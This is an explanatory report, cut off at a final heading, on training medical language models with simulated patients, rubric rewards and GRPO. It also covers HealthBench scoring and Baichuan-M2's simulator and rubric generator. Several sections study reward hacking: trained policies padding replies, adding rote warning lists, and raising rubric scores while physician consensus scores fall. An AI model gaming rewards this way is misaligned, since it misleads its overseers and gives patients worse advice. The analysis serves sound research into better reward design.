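# Training medical models for consultation with simulated patients and rubric rewards

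## How a consultation is turned into a reward

Rubric-based training for medical consultation teaches a large language model to act as a doctor talking with a patient. A second language model plays the patient, and a third compares the doctor model's replies with a list of clinical criteria, such as "asks when the pain began" or "recommends an antibiotic without reason". The points a reply earns become its reward, and training adjusts the doctor model to make replies with higher rewards more likely. Several teams have used this method since 2025. The best-known result is Baichuan-M2, which the Chinese company Baichuan trained with simulated patients and machine-written criteria.

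A rubric is a list of criteria, each a statement that is true or false of a given reply. Each criterion has a weight, which is positive for things a doctor should do and negative for things a doctor should avoid. Teams turned to rubrics because the older method of rewarding medical models for correct exam answers leaves out most of what happens in a consultation.

### Why exam questions do not train a model to consult

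Training by reward has had its clearest successes where a computer can check the result, as with a sum or a program that has to run. Multiple-choice medical questions can also be checked this way, with a few lines of code that give a reward of 1 if the model chooses the correct option and 0 if it doesn't. *Baichuan-M2* (2025), the technical report on the model of that name, states that models with good marks on the United States medical licensing examination often do worse at practical clinical decisions, but it does not measure this gap. A single case is enough to show where the gap would come from.

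An examiner might describe a 58-year-old man who has had pressure behind the breastbone for forty minutes, spreading to his left arm, and who is sweating and takes tablets for high blood pressure, then ask for the next step. That description already contains all the facts that matter. The patient would more likely type that he has a pressure in his chest and it is probably something he ate. He knows about the arm and the sweating but not that they matter, so he may mention them only if someone asks. A model rewarded only for picking an option has never been rewarded for asking a question. *Baichuan-M3* (2026), the report on the successor model, calls the result "inquiry inertia", meaning that the model has the medical knowledge but does not seek the missing evidence.

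Consultations are also hard to reward because they run over many exchanges. A question asked in the second exchange may matter only in the eighth, when the answer rules out a drug. If the reward depends only on the final diagnosis, it gives little information about which questions helped. There is also no single correct wording. One good doctor tells the man to call an ambulance and asks about his tablets while he waits for it, and another does the same in half the words and a different order. A program that compared both with a stored model answer could easily mark one of them wrong. With a rubric, both are judged on the same yes-or-no questions.

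### The behaviours that the criteria describe

History-taking means asking the patient for the facts needed to make a diagnosis and judge risk. When a woman says she is always tired, her doctor asks how she sleeps, whether her periods are heavy and what medicines she takes.

A patient's answer can change the course of a consultation if it reveals a red flag, which is a symptom or finding that suggests a dangerous condition. For example, back pain after a day of gardening is usually harmless, but back pain with new numbness around the groin and trouble passing urine can mean pressure on the nerves at the base of the spine.

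A red flag normally calls for escalation, which means directing the patient to more urgent or more specialised care. For example, if a customer asks a pharmacist for a cream for one hot, swollen calf, the pharmacist escalates by sending her to hospital the same day.

Safety-netting advice is for patients who are going home. Edwards, Ridd and colleagues (2019), in *Safety netting in routine primary care consultations*, define it as information that helps patients or carers recognise when they need further medical help because the condition has not improved, has changed or worries them. For example, a doctor might tell the parents of a coughing toddler to bring him back the same day if he stops drinking or starts to breathe fast. *Development of a tool for coding safety-netting behaviours in primary care* counts advice as safety-netting only if it takes the form "if x happens then do y", and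 classes a fixed review, such as an appointment for Thursday, as ordinary follow-up.

The term goes back to Roger Neighbour, who in 1987 had general practitioners ask themselves three questions: what do I expect to happen if I am right, how will I know if I am wrong, and what would I do then? *Optimising GPs’ communication of advice to facilitate patients’ self-care and prompt follow-up*, a review of the practice, explains that doctors do this because most primary care consultations end without a definitive diagnosis. The behaviour suits rubrics because observers can check for it. Edwards and colleagues, for example, used a coding tool to mark where the advice occurred in recordings of 318 British consultations.

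All of these can be rubric criteria, but some omissions do much more harm than others. Failing to ask about the family's health may change nothing. If the model doesn't tell a man with a heart attack to go to hospital, good questioning can't make up for it. The reward calculation has to account for this difference.

### From a reply to a learning signal

In reinforcement learning, the model being trained is called the policy. It uses a very large set of stored numbers to assign a probability to every possible next word. The policy writes a reply, the reply receives a score, and an algorithm adjusts the numbers to make high-scoring replies more likely. This method doesn't require anyone to write a correct reply for the policy to copy.

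Another language model, called the judge model, scores the replies because training produces far too many for physicians to read. The judge receives the conversation and the criteria, and returns yes or no for each criterion. For a criterion with a negative weight, "yes" means that the unwanted behaviour is present.

Most systems in this field use some form of Group Relative Policy Optimization (GRPO), an algorithm from *DeepSeekMath* (2024). An older method, PPO, trains a separate model to estimate the expected score of a reply, then rewards the policy for exceeding that estimate. GRPO replaces the separate model's estimate with a group average. The policy generates several replies to the same prompt, the judge model scores them, and training makes replies that score above the average more likely and those below it less likely. The usual version subtracts the average from each score and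 divides the result by the spread of the scores, as the textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) explains, while *Baichuan-M2* only subtracts the average.

Only differences within the group count, so a mediocre reply among bad ones becomes more likely. As the textbook points out, every token (a word or part of a word) in a reply receives the same value, so an excellent sentence in a below-average reply becomes less likely along with the rest.

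### The scoring formula and a man with chest pressure

*Baichuan-M3* prints the formula that turns the judge's verdicts into a number. Each criterion has a weight between −10 and 10, and:

reward = (sum of the weights of the criteria met − sum of all negative weights) / (sum of the absolute weights)

The subtraction in the numerator shifts the scale. A reply that meets every negative criterion and no positive one scores exactly 0, and a reply that meets every positive criterion and no negative one scores exactly 1, however many criteria the rubric has. Rewards from short and long rubrics therefore stay comparable.

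In an invented example, a 58-year-old man writes that he feels pressure in his chest. The rubric has seven criteria, and their absolute weights add up to 37.

| Invented criterion | Weight | Sends him to hospital, nothing else | Everything except sending him | The same, and advises waiting |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tells him to call an ambulance now | +9 | yes | no | no |
| Asks when it began | +5 | no | yes | yes |
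| Asks whether it spreads and whether he is sweating | +5 | no | yes | yes |
| Asks about past illness and medicines | +4 | no | yes | yes |
| Says when to seek help again | +3 | no | yes | yes |
| Acknowledges his worry | +3 | no | yes | yes |
| Advises waiting at home | −8 | no | no | yes |
| **Reward** | | 17/37 = 0.46 | 28/37 = 0.76 | 20/37 = 0.54 |

The reply that may save the patient's life gets the lowest score. The thorough reply that never mentions an ambulance earns 0.76, and it still scores higher than the potentially life-saving reply when it also tells him to sit at home and see how he feels. Each weight in the table looks reasonable on its own. The ambulance item has by far the largest weight, 9, but five smaller items add up to 20.

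GRPO makes a reply more or less likely depending on how far it scores above or below the average of its group. Suppose the policy writes these three replies and a fourth, a vague sentence that meets no criterion. The fourth still scores 8/37, or 0.22, because it doesn't advise him to wait. The group average is 0.49, so the thorough reply is 0.26 above it, the reply that advises waiting is 0.05 above, and the reply that sends him to hospital is 0.03 below. Training therefore makes "call an ambulance now" slightly less likely and "wait at home" slightly more likely, even though the rubric gives the first its largest positive weight and penalizes the second heavily.

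The formula favors the complete reply, with the ambulance and all the questions, which would score 1.0 and get the largest push if it turned up in the group. Adding it as a fifth member raises the average to 0.59, but the thorough reply without the ambulance still gets +0.16, while the short correct one gets −0.14. Much therefore depends on how often the policy produces the complete reply. *Scoring Higher, Answering Worse* (2026), a study of this kind of reward in clinical replies, gives a reason to expect trouble. The right decision about urgency takes clinical reasoning that the policy does not reliably have, whereas a reminder to drink enough takes almost no effort. When both earn points at a fixed rate, the easy points are the rational target. The paper offers this as an argument about the objective and does not claim to have proved where training must end up.

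### Raising the price of the mistake

Even the heaviest penalty on the scale for the fatal omission leaves the thorough reply without the ambulance ahead of the reply that only sends him to hospital. If the rubric gains an eighth criterion, "delays an emergency referral", at −10, the absolute weights add up to 47 and the negative ones to −18. The reply that only sends him to hospital then scores (9 + 18)/47 = 27/47, or 0.57. The thorough reply without the ambulance scores (20 − 10 + 18)/47 = 28/47, or 0.60.

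With the penalty, the reply that also advises waiting drops to 20/47, or 0.43, which correctly ranks it below the ambulance reply. The gap shrinks from 0.30 to 0.02, but the wrong reply still scores higher than the ambulance reply. If the designer also raises the ambulance criterion from +9 to its maximum of +10, those two replies tie at 28/48.

The short correct reply outscores the thorough wrong one only if the weight for sending him plus the penalty for not sending him exceeds the total weight of everything else a reply can earn. Weights run from -10 to 10, so that sum cannot exceed 20 unless the designer writes the same failure into several criteria. The other criteria in this small rubric already total 20, so the two replies tie. The medical training rubrics in *Scoring Higher, Answering Worse* had 20 or 30 items.

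That paper also tested the designer's remedy, adjusting the weights and penalties, on a real model. The researchers trained Qwen3-4B, a small open model, on medical prompts with GRPO and a weighted sum much like the formula above. They then scored it on HealthBench, OpenAI's test of health conversations. Its score on the detailed criteria for each case, the kind that training rewards, rose from 26.6 to 32.1. Its score on a separate set of physician consensus criteria, which measure whether the reply gets the decision right for this user, fell from 54.1 to 26.0. The researchers then tripled the weight of the critical criteria, set the weights of formatting items and duplicates to zero, and added a small penalty for needless tests. With these changes, the consensus score was 25.3, no better than before.

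A check that required no training supports the same conclusion. The researchers edited the untrained model's answers to 300 clinical cases and recorded how the reward changed. Deleting the critical recommendation lowered the reward by 0.9 points, while naming a concrete medical item without analysing it raised the reward by 7.3. A harmless paraphrase changed the reward by about one point, so the effect of deleting the most important advice was no larger than the noise.

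These figures come from single replies scored by a language model, so they do not apply directly to a model that questions a simulated patient for ten turns. The compensation, however, happens because the formula adds its terms together, so it does not depend on the number of turns.

### What a veto would change

A veto is a failure that overrides all other points. Instead of a further subtraction, the reward is multiplied by 1 if the reply avoids the failure and by 0 if it does not. In the invented case, the thorough reply without the ambulance now scores 0.76 × 0 = 0, and the one that advises waiting also scores 0. The short reply, which includes the ambulance, keeps its 0.46. The average for the group of four drops to 0.11, so the short reply gets a push of +0.34 and each of the others gets −0.11. A reply cannot recover the points by asking more good questions, and adding criteria to the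 rubric does not weaken the veto.

Some rubrics already reflect part of this idea, but without the arithmetic. *Rubrics as Rewards* (2025) sorts criteria into categories and instructs the model that writes them to reserve "Essential" for facts or safety checks whose "omission invalidates the response". Under a weighted sum, however, a reply that fails an essential criterion loses only the points for that criterion. Two recent methods outside medicine include the multiplier. *CARE* (2026) multiplies the score by the yes-or-no verdict on each of a set of constraints against reward hacking (raising the score without the improvement it should measure), so one violation brings the total to zero. *Reinforcement Learning with Robust Rubric Rewards* (2026) sets the reward to zero when a reply fails one essential criterion or only partly meets two.

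The closest trial on clinical replies is the remedy in *Scoring Higher, Answering Worse*, a veto that applies only within groups of criteria. A model sorts each rubric into two to five groups that follow the phases of care. A group earns its weight only if all its criteria hold and a "failure clause", such as a delay to urgent care, does not apply. The groups' points are then added. In the chest-pressure rubric, the ambulance and the advice to wait could form one group (weight 17), the three questions another (14), and the remaining two items a third (6). A reply that sends him by ambulance and does nothing else would score 17/37, or 0.46. A reply that does everything except send him would score 20/37, or 0.54, even if it also advised waiting, because the first group is already lost. The gap is much smaller than with the plain sum, but the reply that fails to send him still scores higher.

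With this grouping, the trained model scored 36.8 on the physicians' criteria, well above the 26.0 it scored with the plain sum but well below the 54.1 of the model before training. The failure clauses probably account for little of the improvement over the plain sum, since removing the explicit ones lowered the score by only 2.3 points. The score was almost the same, 36.7, when the judge model read the whole list and gave one overall mark with no veto. There is good evidence that adding up separate criteria does harm, but the paper did not test a strict veto over the whole reply, so whether that is the best remedy remains open.

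A strict veto also has a drawback. If every reply in a group fails it, they all score zero and none is above the average, so the policy learns nothing from that patient, even if some replies asked better questions than others. *Scoring Higher, Answering Worse* reports a similar problem. When the researchers merged each rubric into a single all-or-nothing item, about two thirds of the groups received identical rewards. Multiplying a failing reply's score by a small fraction instead of zero would reduce the problem. With a fraction of 0.1, the thorough reply without the ambulance falls from 0.76 to 0.08, far below the short correct one, and differences among the failing replies remain. *Baichuan-M3* uses fractions of this kind for single steps of a consultation.

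A veto also makes the whole reward depend on one verdict from the judge model, which can be wrong. On HealthBench's criteria for emergency referrals, the model that scored the evaluation in *Scoring Higher, Answering Worse* agreed with physicians about as well as they agreed with one another, but that agreement was only 0.65, where 1 would be full agreement.

The wording of the condition matters as much as the multiplier. One real reply in the same paper told the user to call 911, but only after 2,165 characters of other material. It would pass a veto that only checks whether the reply mentions calling an ambulance, but fail one that requires the instruction in the opening lines. A policy can also avoid the veto by sending every patient with a strained chest muscle to hospital, and no criterion in the invented rubric would deduct points for that.

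## HealthBench: physicians' criteria as the common yardstick

The declining scores in *Scoring Higher, Answering Worse* come from HealthBench, OpenAI's public test of health conversations. The developers of Baichuan-M2, Baichuan-M3 and several rival medical models also report HealthBench scores, so most comparisons between models trained with rubrics rely on this one test.

### What the test contains

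OpenAI released HealthBench in May 2025, with a paper by Arora, Wei, Soskin Hicks and colleagues. The benchmark has 5,000 conversations between a language model and either a member of the public or a health professional. According to Fierce Healthcare's *OpenAI pushes further into healthcare with release of HealthBench*, OpenAI built it with 262 physicians who had practised in 60 countries, and its rubrics contain 48,562 different criteria. Some conversations are synthetic, and others come from people trying to make models fail.

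The model under test reads a conversation and writes the next reply. A judge model then marks each criterion for that conversation as met or not met. Heo, Han, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *KMed-31B Technical Report*, an account of a medical model built on Google's Gemma, give the scoring rule:

score = (sum of the weights of the criteria met, negative ones included) / (sum of the positive weights)

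The test result is the average score over all conversations, cut off at 0 and 1 and usually multiplied by 100. The formula does not shift the scale as the *Baichuan-M3* reward does, so a single bad reply can score below zero, but it adds up points in the same way. In the invented chest-pressure case, the positive weights total 29. The reply that only sends the man to hospital scores 9/29, or 0.31, and the thorough reply without the ambulance scores 20/29, or 0.69. If the thorough reply also advises him to wait at home, it scores 12/29, or 0.41, which is still more than the reply that may save him. HealthBench can therefore miss the fault that a summed training reward produces.

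Each conversation belongs to one of seven themes: emergency referrals, context seeking, hedging (how the reply handles uncertainty), global health, health data tasks, communication, and complex responses. The criteria fall under five axes: accuracy, completeness, context awareness, communication quality, and instruction following. The context-seeking theme is the closest to history-taking. No theme or axis separately measures safety-netting (telling people when to come back), so a rise in the overall score is weak evidence that a model has learned to do it.

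Rubrics vary in size. *Does the Citation Matter?* (2026), which used them to grade 3,474 AI-written summaries in Google's search results, counted a median of 12 criteria per summary, with a range from 2 to 48. About 30% of the criteria described content to avoid. Most were written for one conversation, while about 15% came from a list of 34 consensus criteria that many conversations share.

Two subsets of HealthBench are scored separately. HealthBench Hard consists of 1,000 conversations that OpenAI selected because even the strongest models did badly on them. HealthBench Consensus uses only the 34 shared criteria. The trained model in *Scoring Higher, Answering Worse* got worse on these criteria.

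### What a criterion can detect

Suppose a man writes that he has had a bad headache since yesterday. The rubric might contain these three invented criteria:

- "Says that a sudden, severe headache needs emergency care."
- "Asks whether the headache came on suddenly."
- "Advises seeking help if a fever or stiff neck develops."

The criterion on emergency care checks whether the reply includes the warning. Like the criterion on calling an ambulance, it doesn't measure how late in the reply the warning comes or whether the model sends everyone to hospital. Detecting needless referrals requires other conversations, in which people have harmless headaches and a criterion with a negative weight penalizes sending them to hospital.

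The criterion on onset is a fair test of whether the model can identify the missing fact, but it gives the same credit to a reply that asks only about onset and to one that asks fourteen other questions as well. Someone with a headache may answer a single question but give up on a list of fifteen.

The follow-up criterion describes safety-netting advice, but a policy can learn to satisfy it by adding a standard list of warning signs to every reply. Also requiring a time limit and a place to seek care would make the criterion harder to satisfy by rote, although a policy could still learn a longer standard paragraph.

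### No patient answers

HealthBench grades one message in a fixed conversation, and the test ends there even when that message is a question, so the man with the headache never replies. If he said that the pain came on within a minute while he was lifting a box, a doctor would skip the remaining questions and send him to hospital. HealthBench measures whether the model asks about onset, but not whether it would recognise the danger in his answer.

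Some of the conversations contain several earlier exchanges, but these were fixed in advance. The model under test did not choose the questions in them, so the benchmark doesn't test how its own bad questions would affect the rest of the conversation.

The single-message format also makes good replies longer. In a live consultation, the doctor can ask about onset, wait for the answer, and give advice that fits it. A model with a single message has to ask the question and also cover both possible answers. Some of the length in high-scoring replies is therefore a reasonable response to the test rather than a sign of reward hacking.

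KMed-31B improved on this test without holding any consultations during training. Heo and colleagues used simulated conversations in which the user at first withholds some details, but only as prompts for single replies, so the model's own questions were never answered. With this training and the rest of the team's recipe, the score on context-seeking conversations in HealthBench Hard rose from 22.9 to 47.3. The model probably became better at noticing missing facts, but the higher score isn't evidence that it can gather those facts over ten turns.

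### How well the judge model agrees with physicians

OpenAI originally used GPT-4.1 as the judge model. To check it, OpenAI collected 60,896 physician verdicts on 29,511 replies and compared them with the model's verdicts. The comparison used macro-F1, which scores "met" and "not met" separately and averages the two scores. Scoring them separately matters when most verdicts are "met", because a useless judge that always returned "met" would still agree with physicians most of the time.

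GPT-4.1 had a macro-F1 of 0.709 out of 1. *Does the Citation Matter?* repeated the check on a sample of 3,000 replies and got 0.707. Suppose physicians mark 80 of 100 criteria as met and 20 as not met. A judge that agrees on 72 of the 80 but only 10 of the 20 has a macro-F1 of 0.71. It agrees with the physicians 82% of the time but misses half of the unmet criteria.

Physicians agree with one another only slightly more than judge models agree with them. *JHealthBench-L* (2026), a Japanese adaptation of the test, includes 52 cases from OpenAI's check. On these cases, agreement among physicians was 0.728, while the judge models the team tried reached 0.667 to 0.674, all well below 1. The 0.65 for emergency referrals in *Scoring Higher, Answering Worse* is similar.

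The Japanese team also had two physicians independently grade replies with its own version of the rubrics. Over 78 cases, their scores for the same reply differed by an average of 0.235, or about 24 points on the usual scale. Averaging over thousands of replies removes much of the random disagreement from a benchmark score. In training, though, each reply's reward depends on a few verdicts about that reply, so the noise is much larger relative to the differences the policy is supposed to learn from.

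OpenAI's check, though large, covers only the 34 consensus criteria, while most of the points on the full test come from criteria that physicians wrote for individual conversations. Averaging also does not cancel errors that are mostly in the same direction.

### Longer replies score higher

A longer reply has more chances to meet positive criteria. OpenAI acknowledges that developers could use this to raise scores without making replies any safer or more useful, and it now adjusts its published scores for length. The method appeared with HealthBench Professional, a second test that OpenAI released in April 2026. OpenAI's *GPT-5.6* (2026), a system card (the safety and test report that accompanies a release), explains that OpenAI ran several of its own models at different verbosity settings and fitted a straight line to the results. The adjusted score is:

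adjusted score = raw score − rate × (length in characters − 2,000)

A reply of 2,000 characters, roughly a page, keeps its raw score. For each additional 500 characters, the length adjustment subtracts 3.92 points on HealthBench Hard, 2.99 on the full HealthBench, 1.47 on HealthBench Professional and 0.20 on HealthBench Consensus. Shorter replies gain points at the same rate. Length barely affects scores on the consensus criteria, though that may be partly because OpenAI's models already score about 95 on them and have little left to gain.

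Adjusting for length can reverse a result for models trained with rubrics. When it answers without reasoning first, KMed-31B has a raw score of 41.9 on HealthBench Hard, compared with 38.6 for GPT-5.6 Sol and 23.0 for the Gemma model it started from. After adjustment, KMed-31B scores 25.3, GPT-5.6 Sol 41.2 and the Gemma model 18.5, so the gain from training shrinks from 18.9 points to 6.8. KMed-31B's replies averaged about 4,100 characters, compared with 1,700 for GPT-5.6 Sol. The raw scores by axis also suggest that longer replies account for much of the gain: completeness rose by 24 points and accuracy by 9, while communication quality fell by 3.

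Heo and colleagues also linked the length to the reward formula in an experiment. They trained two versions of their model on the same kind of rubric for 200 steps. For one, the judge model checked each criterion and the reward was the weighted total. For the other, the judge read the whole rubric and gave one overall mark.

| Reward in training | Hard, raw | Hard, adjusted | Professional, raw | Professional, adjusted |
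|---|---|---|---|---|
| Weighted total | 56.2 | 3.8 | 68.3 | 44.6 |
| One overall mark | 50.5 | 31.9 | 64.1 | 53.5 |

Training with the weighted total gives better results in both raw comparisons and worse results in both length-adjusted ones. The model's replies grew to about twice the length of the others, and the gap between its raw score of 56.2 and its adjusted score of 3.8 implies an average of about 8,700 characters on HealthBench Hard. The suggested explanation is that a judge giving an overall mark eventually stops raising it as a reply adds more, whereas a weighted total increases with each further rubric item met. Most configurations in the report had only one training run, so small differences mean little, but this difference is not small.

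Rubric rewards don't always lengthen replies. In *Health-SCORE* (2026), training a health model with reusable criteria cut its average answer from 683 tokens to 364, and training with human-written rubrics cut it to 425. *Health-SCORE* cautions that short replies can still contain shortcuts, such as a learned template.

The length adjustment is crude. Its rates come from OpenAI's models at the lengths those models produce, so the linear relationship should not be expected to hold for replies four times as long. It also fails for very short replies. An empty reply meets no criteria but would still score 15.7 points on HealthBench Hard because it is 2,000 characters below the reference length. That is more than the version trained on the weighted total received. The adjusted score is useful for spotting gains that came from length, but training a policy directly on it would reward shorter replies.

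Another medical test, *An evidence-traceable benchmark of clinical reasoning in large language models* (2026), partly addresses this problem. It sets a reply's score to zero for any safety-critical error before adjusting for length, so being brief cannot raise the score.

### HealthBench Professional and recent scores

HealthBench Professional contains 525 conversations that physicians wrote while testing a chat assistant for clinicians (Soskin Hicks, Trofimov and colleagues at OpenAI, *HealthBench Professional*). They cover consultation on cases, writing and documentation, and medical research. OpenAI chose them from 15,079 conversations, according to *MDIA* (Cruz and Rey-Blanco, 2026), a company's paper about its own diagnostic system. About a third of the 525 are red-teaming attempts, in which the physician tried to provoke a bad reply, and the selection over-represents hard conversations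 by a factor of 3.5.

The mistakes to catch are often easy to miss because the request looks ordinary. For example, Cruz and Rey-Blanco designed their system to stop a translated leaflet from recommending loperamide, a drug against diarrhoea, to a patient who also has a fever. Loperamide can be harmful when an infection is causing the diarrhoea, so a faithful translation without a warning would be a bad answer.

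OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) gives scores on all four variants. The values below include OpenAI's correction of 22 September, which replaced results from a misconfigured run.

| Test | GPT-5.6 Sol, adjusted (raw) | GPT-6 Astra, adjusted (raw) | Astra's mean reply length, characters |
|---|---|---|---|
| HealthBench | 57.0 (55.6) | 58.3 (56.9) | 1,760 |
| HealthBench Hard | 33.1 (31.1) | 36.6 (34.2) | 1,697 |
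| HealthBench Consensus | 95.5 (95.3) | 95.5 (95.4) | 1,742 |
| HealthBench Professional | 60.5 (64.1) | 64.7 (68.2) | 3,185 |

OpenAI believes that the original HealthBench is "approaching a noise ceiling" for the strongest models and recommends HealthBench Professional for measuring further progress. A noise ceiling is plausible, given how often physicians disagree about single criteria. The original test can still measure improvement in the smaller models that most teams train with rubrics. It also fits these teams' purpose better, because the user in HealthBench Professional is a clinician and the model has no patient to question.

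Scores from different papers are hard to compare. Heo and colleagues, using GPT-5-mini as the judge, measured 36.1 for GPT-5.6 Sol with reasoning on HealthBench Hard, while OpenAI's card lists a raw score of 31.1. KMed-31B with reasoning led the Heo team's comparison on that benchmark with a raw 51.5, but this can't be compared with Astra's 34.2. On HealthBench Professional, the team found that Claude Opus 5 led with a raw 69.2. Cruz and Rey-Blanco's system scored 62.7 with GPT-5.4 as the judge and 65.9 with Gemini 2.5 Pro. It gained five to six points when given the whole conversation instead of only the last message, a choice that affects the 22% of cases with follow-up questions.

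Another problem with a public test is that developers can use it to guide development. Heo and colleagues report that Cura 1T's developers used feedback from HealthBench to refine their training data and choose between versions of the medical model, which has a reported score of 66.2 on HealthBench Professional.

### Why doctors score lower than models

OpenAI also had physicians write replies to HealthBench conversations. The Decoder's *OpenAI says its latest models outperform doctors in medical benchmark* reports that physicians working alone scored lowest. Physicians could improve replies from the September 2024 models by editing them, but by April 2025, unedited replies from OpenAI's GPT-4.1 and o3 scored higher than those physicians wrote.

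On HealthBench Professional, physician-written replies scored 43.7 and GPT-5.4 scored 48.1. The same model scored 59.0 inside ChatGPT for Clinicians, a product with clinical search. The physicians had unlimited time and internet access, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI says its new ChatGPT for Clinicians outperforms doctors on clinical tasks*. The model alone beat the physicians by only 4.4 points, so most of ChatGPT for Clinicians' 15-point lead over them comes from what the product adds to the model.

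On one reading, a low score means that a doctor's reply left out things other doctors thought important, because physicians wrote the criteria. This reading is harder to dismiss because many of the cases come from attempts to expose the weaknesses of models, not doctors. OpenAI's *Improving health intelligence in ChatGPT* (2026) adds some support from a comparison without rubrics, in which a separate panel of physicians judged 3,500 replies from doctors and several models. The panel rated GPT-5.5 Instant higher than the doctors. It also found that the model less often failed to ask for more context, missed a needed referral, or missed a red flag, which is a clinical failure regardless of writing style.

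The other reading is that the test measures a kind of writing that doctors rarely do. OpenAI cautioned in 2025 that doctors don't normally answer medical questions in chat-style replies. Doctors tend to ask two questions and wait for the answers, which is good practice in a clinic but earns no HealthBench points for the advice that would have come next. Length probably added to the gap in 2025, before OpenAI introduced its length adjustment. Length is a weaker explanation for HealthBench Professional if the published scores already include that adjustment. *InclusionMed* (2026), a later benchmark that adopts the test, implies that they do by treating the adjusted score as standard procedure.

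In OpenAI's own results, whether a model beats doctors depends on the measure. GPT-5.5 Instant, which the panel preferred to doctors, scores 38.4 on HealthBench Professional after adjustment and 40.7 before, both below the doctors' 43.7. The panel judged representative health conversations, while HealthBench Professional uses difficult requests from clinicians, so both results can be right. Neither result alone supports a general claim that models beat doctors or that doctors beat models. OpenAI also ran both comparisons, and the panel rated completeness among other qualities, so a preference for fuller replies could have influenced the panel too.

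Taking these comparisons at face value seems right for omissions in a single typed reply. It doesn't extend to consultations, because neither the doctor nor the model could hear the patient's answer in any of the comparisons. Doctors also score below the model on ScanBench, a history-taking checklist, which again raises the question of whether a longer list of questions makes for a better history.

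## Baichuan-M2: a patient simulator and a rubric generator

HealthBench ends after one message, so it can't test what a model does with a patient's answer. In September 2025, Baichuan's developers described a training system in which a simulated patient answers the model's questions, and Baichuan-M2, the model they trained with it. Baichuan-M2 has 32 billion parameters, and anyone can download it.

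The developers use the term "verifier system" for everything that produces the reward. For M2, this includes the judge model, a patient simulator that works from a case record and a personality description, and a rubric generator trained to write the criteria for a given case or stretch of dialogue.

### A patient with a record and a temperament

The simulator builds on one that Liu, Tu and colleagues (2025) presented in *Exploring the Inquiry-Diagnosis Relationship with Advanced Patient Simulators*. Each simulated patient starts from a script. The medical part comes from a real record with the identifying details removed. The developers choose records to cover different specialties, ages, combinations of illnesses, and both common and rare diseases. They add a social background and a personality, drawing on the Myers-Briggs questionnaire, which sorts people into sixteen types.

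These additions matter because the same illness can lead to very different conversations. In an invented example, the 58-year-old with pressure in his chest might be a blunt retired driver who answers "forty minutes" and nothing else. With the same record but a different personality, he might ask whether he is dying before answering any questions. A doctor model trained only with the blunt driver would get no practice calming a frightened patient and then returning to the medical history.

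### Keeping the patient in role

The developers divided the work of playing the patient among three modules, each of which prevents a different failure.

The termination gate determines whether the consultation is over. Without it, the language models playing doctor and patient can keep exchanging thanks and good wishes long after the doctor has given a diagnosis and a plan, and the policy learns nothing about medicine from those exchanges.

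The affective unit gives the patient's answer a tone that fits the patient's personality and social background, so that simulated patients don't all talk like medical records. Real patients seldom say "retrosternal pressure radiating to the left arm", and a policy trained on patients who did would get little practice with ordinary speech.

The fact unit checks the answer against the script to guard against invented symptoms, which would lead the policy to pursue a disease the patient does not have. It also guards against answers that reveal too much. If the man is asked when the pain began and also mentions his arm, the sweating and his tablets, the policy no longer needs to ask about them. The simulator was built to reward history-taking, and it can't do that if the patient volunteers the history.

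The developers tested a baseline in which DeepSeek-V3, a large general-purpose model, played the patient. As it expressed more personality, it scored lower on factual consistency and on privacy, which means withholding information the doctor has not asked for. This makes sense, since a model playing a talkative, worried character will tend to embellish and volunteer information. This trade-off is a good reason to have one module phrase the answer and another check it.

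A low privacy score can still be realistic, because many anxious patients do tell the doctor everything at once. A simulator with perfect privacy would miss this behavior. The developers have not fully resolved this conflict between privacy and realism. *Baichuan-M3* reports that M2's simulator became unstable when it played proactive patients, and the successor uses passive ones.

Personality also doesn't capture how vaguely real patients describe their symptoms, which makes history-taking difficult. A man may say that his chest "feels funny" and leave out the important detail until someone asks for it directly. *Think Like a Doctor* (2026), a paper on diagnosis through conversation, argues that simulated personas mostly control how patients communicate and what they remember. It therefore adds vague symptom description as a separate trait to an existing simulator, PatientSim. M2's patients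 could be short-tempered or frightened and still describe their pain more precisely than most real patients do.

The records may add to this precision, because doctors often write them after they know the diagnosis. *Where Does Hindsight Enter Clinical Agent Benchmarks?* (2026) examined this effect in records from one American centre. The diagnosis was markedly easier for models to reach from the case text than from the structured information available when the patient arrived, and deleting the names of diagnoses did not remove the advantage. Part of that advantage could be history that a doctor would have obtained at the bedside anyway, and the study could not separate this from hindsight. The risk for M2 is that the script contains mainly the facts that turned out to matter, so almost any sensible question gets a useful answer.

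### Who writes the criteria

Every new stretch of dialogue needs its own rubric. Training requires far more rubrics than physicians could write, so the developers trained a model to write them.

The developers first collected prompts from medical records, medical reference material and synthetic scenarios. For each prompt, a language model proposed candidate criteria, and clinicians selected the ones that fitted the case and gave each a weight. Other models then expanded this set into a much larger one, and the developers trained the rubric generator on it.

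Clinicians therefore exercise their judgement at the start of the process, when they choose and weight the criteria for the original prompts. When M2 later talks to a simulated patient, the generator applies what it learned from those examples to a conversation that no clinician has read. If it gives "acknowledges the patient's worry" a weight of 6 and "sends him to hospital" a weight of 7, nobody corrects those weights before the reward is used to train the policy.

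The generator's criteria cover seven areas: diagnostic accuracy, the logic of the consultation, appropriate treatment, communication and empathy, ethics and safety, citation of evidence, and clear structure. History-taking falls mostly under the logic of the consultation. Escalation could fall under treatment or safety. As in HealthBench, safety-netting has no area of its own, so a rubric rewards it only if the generator writes a criterion for it.

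### What 92.7% agreement means

To check the generator, the developers had GPT-4.1 compare its rubrics with clinicians' on 100 cases and found 92.7% agreement. GPT-4.1 counted two criteria as a match if they belonged to the same dimension, even when their content differed.

That test is very easy to pass. Suppose a clinician writes "tells him to call an ambulance now" and the generator writes "warns him about the side effects of his tablets". These could count as a match because both concern safety, even though the generated rubric omits the instruction that could save the man's life.

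A generator could match this figure using only the list of dimensions and no information about the patient. As a rough calculation, assume that there are seven equally common dimensions, like the seven areas above, and that a generator distributes 17 criteria among them at random. The chance that at least one lands in the same dimension as a given criterion from a clinician is 1 − (6/7)^17, which is also 92.7%. The real generator surely does better than chance, since its training data came from clinicians' choices.

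The agreement figure is therefore decent evidence that the generated rubrics cover the same broad topics as the clinicians' rubrics, but almost no evidence that their criteria are right for a particular case. It also measures agreement on dimensions, not on weights, which determine whether a thorough reply can outscore a life-saving one.

The developers conclude that the generator can guide clinical reasoning across many scenarios and is a reliable foundation for reinforcement learning. That claim needs a different test, in which clinicians rank several replies to the same patient and the developers check whether the generated rubric produces the same order. This would reveal missing criteria and bad weights, and it would measure how well the rubric ranks replies, which GRPO relies on.

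### How the developers trained the model

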